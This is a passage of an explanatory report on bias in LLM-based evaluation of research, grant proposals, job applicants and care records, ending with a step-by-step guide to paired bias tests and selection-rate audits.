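They also looked for the associations behind the penalty by having another model, GPT-4.1-nano (2025), invent 8,000 CVs for the same authors. It gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 55% of the men and 31% of the women, compared with real American figures of 54% and 41%. It also gave tenure more often to people at prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones. Yet GPT-4o mini's scores hardly differed by sex, so an association that is strong in one model's writing may have little effect on another's judgements.

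Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training has reduced or reversed biases about race and sex but left bias about prestige unchanged because developers haven't targeted it. The small demographic differences in their results are consistent with this explanation. Testing it would require comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model on the same papers.

Both experiments on prestige used models from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for a journal that uses a 2026 model.

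### Whether prestige should count

Prestige could be useful evidence about a paper's quality, because a well-funded laboratory may keep better records or repeat its measurements more often, which readers can't check from the paper. Howell and colleagues reply that the text was identical in every version, so the university's name added no information about the work. That is true within the experiment, because they assigned the names themselves. But the model could not detect this, and among real submissions the name might carry some information. The experiments show that models use prestige, but not that using it makes their judgements less accurate.

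Even if prestige predicts quality on average, using it to score work is unfair to a careful researcher at Bridgewater State, who loses marks because of the work of other people at less prestigious universities. The disadvantage may also grow over her career, because a lower score can keep her paper from being published, and a shorter publication record can then lower her next score.

Human reviewers favour prestige too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top institutions. Neither experiment had people judge the same papers under the same names, so we can't tell whether the models favour prestige more or less than people do.

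### Favoured topics

Removing every name from a paper would still leave its topic. For *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), Thelwall had two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B (both 2025), score 73,489 articles from 15 life-science journals. The prompts used the definition of quality from the UK's national research assessment. Thelwall averaged five scores for each article, then checked which words were more common in the higher-scoring half than in the lower-scoring half.

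GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of articles in the higher-scoring half and 3.2% of those in the lower-scoring half, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% of the higher-scoring articles and 5.3% of the lower-scoring ones. Research on patients and students also tended to score low. Wording also correlated with scores, with "we" much more common in the higher-scoring half. Many of these patterns also appeared within single journals, so differences in quality between journals don't fully explain them.

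This alone doesn't prove bias, because the virus research may have been better. Human experts also have preferences. In the UK's 2021 assessment, they tended to give lower scores to education research and qualitative research.

Comparing the two models gives stronger evidence of bias. Suppose one model scores virus papers 0.4 points above machine-learning papers on average, and the other puts the gap between the same papers at only 0.1. The true difference in quality can't be both, so at least one model must consistently overrate one topic relative to the other. Thelwall found this kind of disagreement between GPT-OSS-120B, which gave relatively high scores to research on viruses and genomes, and Gemma, which gave relatively high scores to research on machine learning.

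The argument does not show which model is biased, and both may be. Agreement between the models does not rule out bias either, since both could be biased against questionnaires.

It also assumes that the two models use the scale in the same way. GPT-OSS-120B's scores were more spread out, with journal averages for titles and abstracts covering a range of 0.48 points, compared with 0.38 for Gemma. Any topic that both models scored highly would therefore gain more from GPT-OSS-120B, which may partly explain why it seemed to favour virus research. But this can't explain the results for "prevalence". That word was more common in articles that Gemma scored low, so a wider spread should have pushed GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them even lower, but they were relatively high.

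Thelwall applied the same reasoning to a single model with two kinds of input. Articles that mentioned patients scored relatively higher when the models read only the title and abstract than when they read the full text. At least one kind of input must therefore give biased scores, and a journal can't assume that scores based on the full text are less biased.

One possible cause is that the two models' training data covered subjects to different extents. Whatever the cause, a funder that used one model for every decision would apply the same preference throughout, whereas the preferences of a group of experts are likely to partly cancel out. Researchers might also learn which proposals the model scores highly and give up survey research.

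### Model scores for grant proposals

Thelwall and colleagues had six open models score the 2,267 UK proposals. When they averaged ten scores from each model for each proposal, the best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Its correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between two panel members. The models saw only two sections of each proposal, so they might do better with the whole document.

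If someone used Gemma to pick the better of two proposals, its choice would match the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the funding call, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

How closely a model agrees with reviewers doesn't show whether it is biased, because random error can lower agreement and copying the reviewers' biases can raise it. For example, Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had open models score 142 proposals from the 1994 Swedish fellowship competition that Wennerås and Wold had made famous. A model that reproduced the original scores perfectly would also have reproduced the penalty for women.

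None of the models came close to matching the experts' scores. The average correlation between the models and the experts was 0.22, and the highest was 0.33, for Gemma 3 27B using titles and summaries. Two expert panels that scored the same proposals had a correlation of 0.62, although only 26 proposals went to two panels. The researchers removed applicants' personal details before scoring, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would have favoured men.

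The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, at 0.34. The full proposals gave no clear improvement over the summaries. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns. They suggest using the scores to break ties between proposals, but in a tie, even a very small preference for a topic or a university would decide who gets the money.

### Faults planted in proposals

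Because there were no right answers to compare reviews with, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, added known faults to six real proposals to the UK's engineering research council. They introduced 42 different faults, one at a time, including inflated budgets, missing key staff and unexplained abbreviations. GPT-OSS-20B (2025) then reviewed the faulty versions, and three other models judged whether each review had criticised the fault.

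The reviews picked up only 21.2% of the faults. They did best when the proposal no longer matched the aims of the funding call, with an average detection score of 0.41 (1 would mean they found every fault). The score for faults of clarity was 0.06, and no review noticed the missing explanations of abbreviations. Thorne and colleagues think the model inferred what the text probably meant and so did not treat the missing explanations as a weakness. Human reviewers had complained about unexplained abbreviations in the original proposals.

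The scores were also unstable. When the model reviewed a whole proposal at once, only about 14% of the variation in its scores reflected differences between proposals, and most of the rest was variation between repeated runs of the same review. Reviewing section by section raised that share to 50%. The share was 11% in a more expensive set-up, where the model played five reviewers with different priorities and then combined their views.

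These tests did not vary the applicant's name or university, but they suggest why status could affect a ranking. If serious faults barely affect a score, and random variation averages out over repeated runs, a small but consistent preference for high-status applicants can account for more of the difference between two proposals' scores.

### The "la Caixa" triage

Funders could limit the harm from bias by using a model only to pick out the weakest proposals. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona does this in its biomedical programme. The programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and has recently funded about 5% to 7% of them. About 200 experts review proposals remotely, and around 80 applicants go on to an interview.

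The foundation trained its model on successful applications from earlier years, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. Like the older hiring tools, the model could therefore reproduce the preferences of the people who chose those applications. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge this danger in automated scoring, giving the example of a program that measures readability and so disadvantages applicants who are not native English speakers.

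In the 2025 round, the model flagged 122 of 714 proposals as unlikely to succeed. Under the procedure Sandström and Thelwall describe, two human experts quickly review each flagged proposal. If both agree that it is weak, the foundation rejects it. Otherwise, it goes to full review by three experts, as do all the unflagged proposals.

The model therefore can't reject anyone by itself, and a weak proposal that it misses still faces the normal competition. People also focus on the proposals that could be wrongly rejected, unlike the manager in the ICO's example, who only glanced at the candidates marked red.

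The two reviewers will catch more of the model's bias if they don't share it. Suppose there are 100 strong proposals on familiar topics and 100 equally strong ones on unusual topics, and the model wrongly flags 10 of the first group and 20 of the second. If each reviewer independently misjudges a strong proposal 20% of the time, both will misjudge 4% of those flagged. The foundation would then lose an average of 0.4 familiar proposals and 0.8 unusual ones. Unusual proposals would still be lost twice as often, but few applicants would be affected.

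The reviewers may also be wary of unusual topics. If both reject half of the strong unusual proposals they receive, the foundation would lose 10 of the 100 unusual proposals but still only 0.4 of the familiar ones. Such wariness is plausible if the model learned its preferences from the decisions of similar experts. The model may also influence the reviewers, who could infer from a request for a quick review that it flagged the proposal.

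*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), which uses 959 proposals to a national programme in India, also warns that early screening can exclude good proposals. The consultancy Technopolis Group adds that the decisive choices in a competitive call are often between proposals in the middle of the ranking, where a tool that removes the weakest ones offers little help.

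Evaluators at "la Caixa" were sceptical of the trial, according to Science|Business. They can spot weak proposals that the model wrongly passes, because those go to full review. Strong proposals that the model and both reviewers reject do not, so the foundation would have to give some rejected proposals a full review to estimate how many strong ones it is losing.

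## Bias in summaries

An evaluator's summary can bias a decision even if it contains no score and no false statement. Recruiters and social workers read summaries because they don't have time for the full records, so a model's choice of facts and words largely determines what they know about a person. A manager who ignores the model's score but relies on its summary may therefore still pass on the model's bias.

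### Two summaries of one record

Suppose a company uses an LLM to summarise performance reviews before it decides on promotions. One review says that an employee managed a team of six for three years and that her colleagues find her direct. Two of her three projects finished on time, and the third finished four months late because a supplier went bankrupt. A model could summarise this in either of these ways:

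> She led a team of six for three years and finished two of her three projects on time. A supplier's bankruptcy delayed the third. Colleagues find her direct, which could help her in a senior role.

> One of her projects finished four months late. She has some experience of supervising a small team. Colleagues find her direct, so she may need support in working with others.

Neither summary contradicts the review, but the first makes a much better case for promoting her. It includes the two projects that finished on time. The second leaves out those projects and the bankruptcy, so the delay looks like her fault. Real tools also leave out context. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tools that write up doctors' consultations most often omitted patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms patients reported.

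The second summary also opens with the delay, which may affect how the manager reads the rest. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour the start of a text. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) and three small models from 2024 summarised 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. The researchers split each text into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each third. About 6% of summaries were clearly more similar to the beginning than to the middle. Some of these may have been good summaries, since people often make their main point first.

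A summary can state a fact more weakly than the original, for example by turning "led a team of six" into "some experience of supervising a small team". Alessa and colleagues had another model label the tone of every text and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in about 22% of cases. The models tended to flatten the tone, most often changing product reviews from positive to neutral and interviews from negative to neutral. News summaries can also slant a story through what they emphasize and leave out. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 models and found that this kind of slant was often more common in their summaries than in human-written ones.

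A change of tone can affect what readers do. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone, so the effect of a typical summary is probably much smaller.

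Finally, the review doesn't support the conclusion that either summary of the employee draws from the word "direct". Models do the same with real people's words. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), a Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people. A model summarized this as a "hatred for white people".

As with scores, these distortions are bias only if they consistently favour some people over others. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) uses the term "inclusion bias" for bias in a model's choice of content. Researchers distinguish this from linguistic bias, in which a model describes the same content in different words depending on which group it is about.

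### Care records for men and women

Both kinds appear in Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). Rickman took descriptions of older people's care needs that social workers in one London borough wrote between 2010 and 2020, and used Llama 3 to change the person's sex in a second version of each record. Rickman excluded records that would no longer make sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and checked that the two versions of each record otherwise matched. This left records of 617 people.

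Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B were from 2024, while BART and T5 were from 2019 and served as a comparison.

Rickman first measured sentiment, using programs that rate how positive a text is. One program rated the original records differently depending on the person's sex, so Rickman dropped it and used two others, Regard and SiEBERT. Both rated Gemma's summaries as more negative for men, by 0.007 (Regard) and 0.042 (SiEBERT) on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither showed a significant difference for Llama 3.

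In social care, a more negative summary may help men rather than disadvantage them, because people with greater needs are entitled to more help. The two programs' ratings were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09, so sentiment alone is weak evidence of who benefits.

Counting words showed the differences more clearly. The male and female versions of the records contained the same words equally often, so any consistent difference in the summaries came from the model. The table shows how often some of these words appeared in Gemma's summaries.

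| Term | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma's summaries included men's health problems more often and described them more directly. One summary described a man as "unable" to go out into the community, while the summary of the same record for a woman said she could manage her daily activities "despite" her mobility and memory problems. Another summary listed a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, which the woman's version called "subsequent health complications".

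Gemma used the word "text" more for women because it often began their summaries with a phrase like "The text describes", whereas it began men's summaries by describing the person. When the length is limited, this opening leaves less room to mention health problems, which may explain part of the gap.

Gemma could also have produced this pattern by inventing illnesses for men. To check, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a summary included a term that was missing from the original record. The differences therefore came mainly from Gemma omitting women's problems or describing them vaguely.

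Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or any individual word. The 2019 models showed some differences. BART, for example, used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men. Gemma had more words with significant differences than either 2019 model. A newer model is therefore not necessarily fairer, and two models from the same year can behave very differently.

Llama 3's result may not hold for other material. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when it summarised Wikipedia content. The care records were also short, at most 500 words. Rickman did not test whether social workers would offer different care after reading the summaries.

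### Summaries of job candidates

The effects in hiring seem to be smaller or less regular. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave résumés names associated with Black or white men or women, then had six models available by the end of 2024 summarise them. They compared the summaries on five measures, including reading ease, positivity and subjectivity, after checking with HR staff that recruiters would care about such differences. Changing the race suggested by the name made a statistically significant difference in up to 20% of tests, compared with about 3% for sex. Each test covered many summaries, so this does not mean that 20% of individual summaries changed.

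In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for differences that averages would miss. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini, wrote nearly a million summaries of about 1,000 artificial résumés, which were given names that suggested eight combinations of race and sex. The first three sentences of each summary gave facts about the applicant's experience, and the fourth explained how that experience fitted the job. The researchers told the models to refer to every applicant neutrally, for example as "they".

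The factual sentences hardly changed with the applicant's name, and the average tone differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. But in a small share of cases the fourth sentence changed noticeably. For a chief executive post, Llama 3.1 8B's summary included "the ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name. When the same applicant had a Black man's name, the summary included "staff management" and "fiscal accountability", which sounds more like a record of doing the job.

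To see whether such differences matter, Nghiem and colleagues had models score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o mini read the résumés, its scores for the eight versions of an applicant differed by two points or more in 5.4% of cases. This rose to 14.0% when it read only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summaries, but was 5.9% when it read all four, so the facts in the other three sentences removed most of the extra variation. A recruiter who skips to the last sentence of a summary would not get that benefit.

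No group consistently gained or lost from these changes, so most of them are closer to random error than to bias. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the fourth sentence a lot, generating the summary again with the same name also changed it a lot. Names did have some effect of their own in the three open models, where large changes were more common when the name changed than when it stayed the same.

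### Life stories

A person's account of their own life may mention race or sex on every page, so these details are harder to change than the name on a résumé. Subbiah and colleagues therefore compared summaries with the original interviews, in which 154 Americans described the main chapters of their lives. Three small models from 2024 (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) summarised each interview five times and listed the person's core values.

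The researchers measured how closely each summary matched its interview in meaning. They also used lists of words associated with emotions and a program that scores text for warmth and competence. They compared the changes from interview to summary across groups, which partly accounted for differences in the interviewees' lives.

Qwen's summaries were less similar to the interviews for Black men than for any other group. All three models made Black men sound warmer, while white men gained the most in how competent they sounded, which fits an old stereotype. In a more direct test, the researchers added the interviewee's race and sex to the prompt, and all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among Black men's values.

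Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They often found that the models left out or glossed over painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and a summary of another woman's interview did not mention the childhood sexual abuse she had discussed at length.

The psychologists' ratings did not always agree with the automatic measures. They rated Llama 3.1 8B's portrayal of Black interviewees as less warm than its portrayal of white ones (2.25 versus 2.75 out of 4). The program measured the change from the interview to the summary, while the psychologists rated only the summary, so both could be right. But an employer or researcher who relied on a single automatic score might reach the wrong conclusion about which group a model portrays unfavourably.

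The larger Llama model's summaries were more accurate than the smaller one's (3.12 out of 4, compared with 2.71), but they contained stereotypes more often. The psychologists found racial stereotypes in 10% of them, compared with 4% of the smaller model's, and gender stereotypes in 21%, compared with 17%. Eight interviews are too few to establish a general rule about model size, and Seshadri and colleagues saw some signs of the opposite pattern in résumé summaries.

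### Lost ages and minority opinions

A summary can leave out a whole group of people. A treatment that is safe for adults may harm children, so doctors need to know the ages of the people in a trial. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) had three models summarise the studies behind 44 systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier research. They calculated retention, the share of age details in each review's published abstract that also appeared in the model's summary. If the abstract gives five age details and the summary includes four, retention is 0.8 and the omission rate is 0.2.

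| Model | Children | Adults under 60 | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (2025) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (2025) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Longformer (2020) | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

All three models retained the least about adults under 60. However, the gap was small for GPT-4.1 nano, and each group included only 14 or 15 reviews. Telling the models which age group the studies covered didn't reliably help, and GPT-4.1 nano's retention for adults fell to 0.62.

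Aghaebe and colleagues also counted details that a model seemed to have invented, such as a reference to prisoners in a summary about young adults who smoke. This count is less reliable because it includes any detail missing from the published abstract, even if one of the original studies mentions it.

A summary of a public consultation can leave out unpopular opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 (both 2025), on 1,000 opinions about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI had changed people's lives. A program trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary reflected each opinion. Scores were lower for the opinions of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

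The researchers repeated the comparison using a program to pick out opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they instead split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was at most 0.002, so the smaller size of the minority groups doesn't explain the result.

It is less clear how much space a minority opinion should get. A council that wants to know what most residents think could reasonably accept a summary that leaves out a view held by 2% of them. If it wants to know about possible problems with a new road, a single comment that ambulances won't be able to turn around may matter more than all the others.

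These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are only a rough guide to bias in summaries written by a 2026 model.

### Why readers rarely notice

An auditor can easily compare scores and average thousands of them, but the reader of a summary usually sees only one version of one case. If an accurate summary says that Mrs Smith had "health complications", a social worker reading it has no reason to suspect that her record mentions delirium, or that the model would have included this if she were a man.

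A reader who doubts a claim in a summary can check it against the record, but *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omission leaves nothing to look up. To find one, the reader has to read the record that the summary was supposed to replace. Many people won't do that, and *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that internet users who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow.

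Readers who already know the case are more likely to notice what a summary leaves out. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. A recruiter usually knows nothing about an applicant beyond the application, and so is less likely to notice an omission.

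A second AI model may not help much in finding omissions either. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checkers gave the faulty note a lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on their design. When a fact was missing, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues cite another experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness may be specific to AI checkers.

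A reader can find every omission in a summary and still not know whether the model would have left out the same facts about someone else. To show that Gemma played down women's needs, Rickman had to compare its summaries of hundreds of records about women with its summaries of the same records changed to be about men.

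## How to test a tool for bias

Paired tests like Rickman's work for any evaluator. Many audits, including those that New York City requires of hiring tools, simply compare the share of each group that the tool selects. A paired test checks for identical treatment, while comparing selection rates checks for similar results, so a tool can pass one and fail the other.

### Comparing selection rates

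The usual measure is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind parts of those guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, but the ratio is a useful summary with or without the rule.

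A low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply, so testers also calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the tool really selected both groups at the same rate, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. With 100 men and 100 women in the example, z is about 1.5, so the gap could easily be chance. With 200 of each, it is 2.1.

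Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that they could not answer their question with impact ratios. They gave GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and asked it to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. Their 2024 draft, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, explains that the result depended on the cut-off. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often, and if a 3 was enough, there was almost no difference.

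The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes the ratios as "too imprecise to draw strong conclusions". Only about 80 applicants were Hispanic, and if a quarter of a group that size pass, chance alone can move the pass rate by nearly 10 percentage points either way. More applicants would have made the ratios more precise, but could not have separated bias from real differences in quality.

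Gaebler and colleagues used paired tests. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had 11 models from 2023 and 2024 rate them. The models slightly favoured women and non-white applicants. Hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest cut-offs, according to the paper's supplemental material.

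### A paired test, step by step

Suppose an employer uses an LLM to decide which applicants for customer service jobs get a phone interview. A full test has eight steps.

1. Choose the decision and the groups. Test the result that affects applicants, such as who passes the cut-off, and not a score that nobody acts on. Write down in advance which groups to compare and how large a gap would be unacceptable, because it is easy to explain a gap away after seeing it.

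2. Build matched cases. Past applications are good material because they resemble the ones the tool will process. Include plenty of borderline ones, whose results are the most sensitive to a name. Remove anything that would contradict the new identity. Gaebler and colleagues took out mentions of a husband or wife, for example, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities.

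3. Vary one cue, such as the name, and leave everything else alone. In a separate conversation, ask the model which group the applicant seems to belong to. If it can't tell, a finding of no gap may only mean that the cue was too weak.

4. Swap the order. If the tool compares candidates, run every pair both ways round, so that a preference for whoever comes first cancels out. If it assesses people one at a time, start a new conversation for each application.

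5. Repeat some runs with nothing changed, and count how often the answer differs. This shows how much of the difference between two versions is noise. In early trials by Gaebler and colleagues, ratings of the same application varied by around 0.5 points on the five-point scale. Repeats don't replace new cases, though. Ten runs of 100 pairs tell the employer less than one run of 1,000 pairs, because those 100 applications may be unusual.

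6. Test the exact prompt and model version in use, including the company description and the answer format. Karvonen and Marks found that company details alone could bring out a bias. "GPT-4o" is not precise enough as a record, because OpenAI has released several versions under that name. Gaebler and colleagues recorded theirs as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. The prompt shouldn't reveal that this is a test, and the employer should repeat the test whenever it edits the prompt or the supplier changes the model.

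7. Compare the results within each pair. Count unusable answers too, separately for each group. Mixtral 8x7B (2023) gave Gaebler and colleagues no usable rating in nearly a quarter of cases. If most of the unusable answers in a test concerned one group, leaving them out could create a gap or hide one.

8. Correct for the number of comparisons, using one of the methods below.

Trying a few rewordings of the prompt can also show whether the result depends on the exact phrasing. Gaebler and colleagues produced their rewordings by having GPT-4 translate the prompt into another language and back. The results for GPT-3.5 changed only slightly.

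### Calculating the result

Suppose the employer runs 1,000 pairs in which one version has a name associated with group A and the other has a name associated with group B. The table shows how many pairs had each result.

| | B's version advances | B's version is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A's version advances | 400 | 60 |
| A's version is rejected | 30 | 510 |

The callback gap depends only on the pairs with different results:

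Callback gap = (pairs where only A advances − pairs where only B advances) ÷ all pairs

This gives (60 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points, the difference between A's rate (46%) and B's (43%).

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 910 pairs in which both versions got the same result. If the name made no difference, the other 90 should split roughly evenly, like tosses of a coin. With b for the pairs where only A advances and c for those where only B does, the formula is

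McNemar's statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Subtracting 1 makes a false positive slightly less likely. Here the statistic is 29² ÷ 90, or about 9.3. By chance alone, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, and one as high as 9.3 about 0.2% of the time. The employer can be fairly confident that the tool favours group A, but less confident about how much, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points.

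A gap of 3 points is much weaker evidence if the tool's answers are erratic. If only A had advanced in 260 pairs and only B in 230, the gap would be the same, but the statistic would be 841 ÷ 490, or 1.7. Gao and colleagues (2025) found a nearly even split for GPT-oss-120b, which gives a statistic of only about 0.5, even though the model's answers often changed with the name.

A small test can also make a biased tool look fair. With 100 pairs instead of 1,000, the employer might see six pairs where only A advances and three where only B does. The gap is still 3 points, but the statistic is 0.4.

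The example also shows why pairing helps. If the 46% and 43% came from two separate sets of 1,000 applicants, z would be only 1.35. The impact ratio is 0.93, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, but if 10,000 people from group B applied, the group would get about 300 fewer interviews because of the bias.

If a tool gives scores, the employer can average the score differences within pairs and count how many applicants cross the cut-off when the name changes. Soft ratings, if the supplier provides them, can reveal preferences that rounding hides.

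Now suppose the employer makes 20 comparisons across several groups and jobs. Even if the tool has no bias, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will be statistically significant at the 5% level, assuming the comparisons are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each one must be significant at the 0.25% level. The 3-point gap would just meet that threshold, but it would miss the stricter one for 30 comparisons.

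Bonferroni is very strict when there are hundreds of comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and allows a few false alarms. The tester ranks the results from the least to the most likely to be chance, then compares the first of 100 results with a limit of 0.05%, the second with 0.10%, and so on up to 5%. The tester accepts the last result that meets its limit and every result ranked above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

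### Different cues for the same group

Testers can signal that a user is Black through a name, a dialect or an explicit statement, and they often choose just one. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the choice matters. It used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B (both 2024) or GPT-5.2 (2025) for medical, salary or legal advice. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex, which was signalled through first names, earlier conversations, explicit statements or, for race, African American English.

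The choice of cue often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results about which racial group did better. The same was true of sex. The result of a single-cue test would have differed from most of the other cues' results on the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. These figures don't measure how often a test would be wrong, because the majority isn't necessarily right.

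Some cues were too weak to signal the user's race reliably. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a first name, depending on the list of names, and 9.7% of the time from dialect. Gaebler and colleagues had avoided this problem by using full names strongly associated with particular groups, along with matching titles and pronouns. Their models identified the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.

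Other cues change more than the user's apparent identity. Rewriting a question in dialect also changes its vocabulary and grammar. The reading level of a prompt helped to predict the answer in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never identified the dialect writers as Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected those of the other two models, so the wording itself probably caused the effect.

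The study covered advice, so cues may give conflicting results more or less often in hiring. Its recommendation to use several cues that real applicants would give, and to report each result separately, still makes sense for an evaluator. Averaging the results could hide a serious problem. If a tool favoured Black-sounding names by 2 points and penalised African American English by 2 points, the average would be zero, but a Black applicant who used the dialect and had a name with no racial association would still lose 2 points.

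A paired test also covers only the cue the tester varies, so varying only names can miss a penalty for other signs of the same group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the teaching applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple program could still predict race and sex from what was left. This is a good reason to compare selection rates as well.

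### When pooled results hide a gap

Selection rates can mislead if the tester combines results for different jobs. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50% | 35% | 0.7 |
| Job 2 | 35% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Both jobs together | 42.5% | 42.5% | 1.0 |

The combined ratio is 1, but each job fails the four-fifths rule, and z for each is about 2.1. Group B's advantage in job 2 doesn't help a member of group B who wants job 1.

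Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants from each group for job 1 and 20% from each group for job 2. In group A, 80 of 100 people apply for job 1 and the other 20 apply for job 2. In group B, 20 apply for job 1 and 80 apply for job 2. The combined selection rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B, a ratio of 0.54.

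Hidden gaps also occur in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the Stanford-led study of pymetrics, covers about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The tools, which were not LLMs, scored applicants on their results in online games designed to measure traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

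An earlier analysis by the company's own researchers had combined all the positions and found no violation of the four-fifths rule. The new study reproduced that result. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate, for Black applicants, was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants.

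The researchers then analysed each position separately. They included a group only if at least 30 of its members had stated their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants, 136 met both conditions, and about 82 (10.6%) remained after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The corrected figures were 5.3% for Asian applicants, 0.8% for Hispanic applicants and 0.5% for white applicants.

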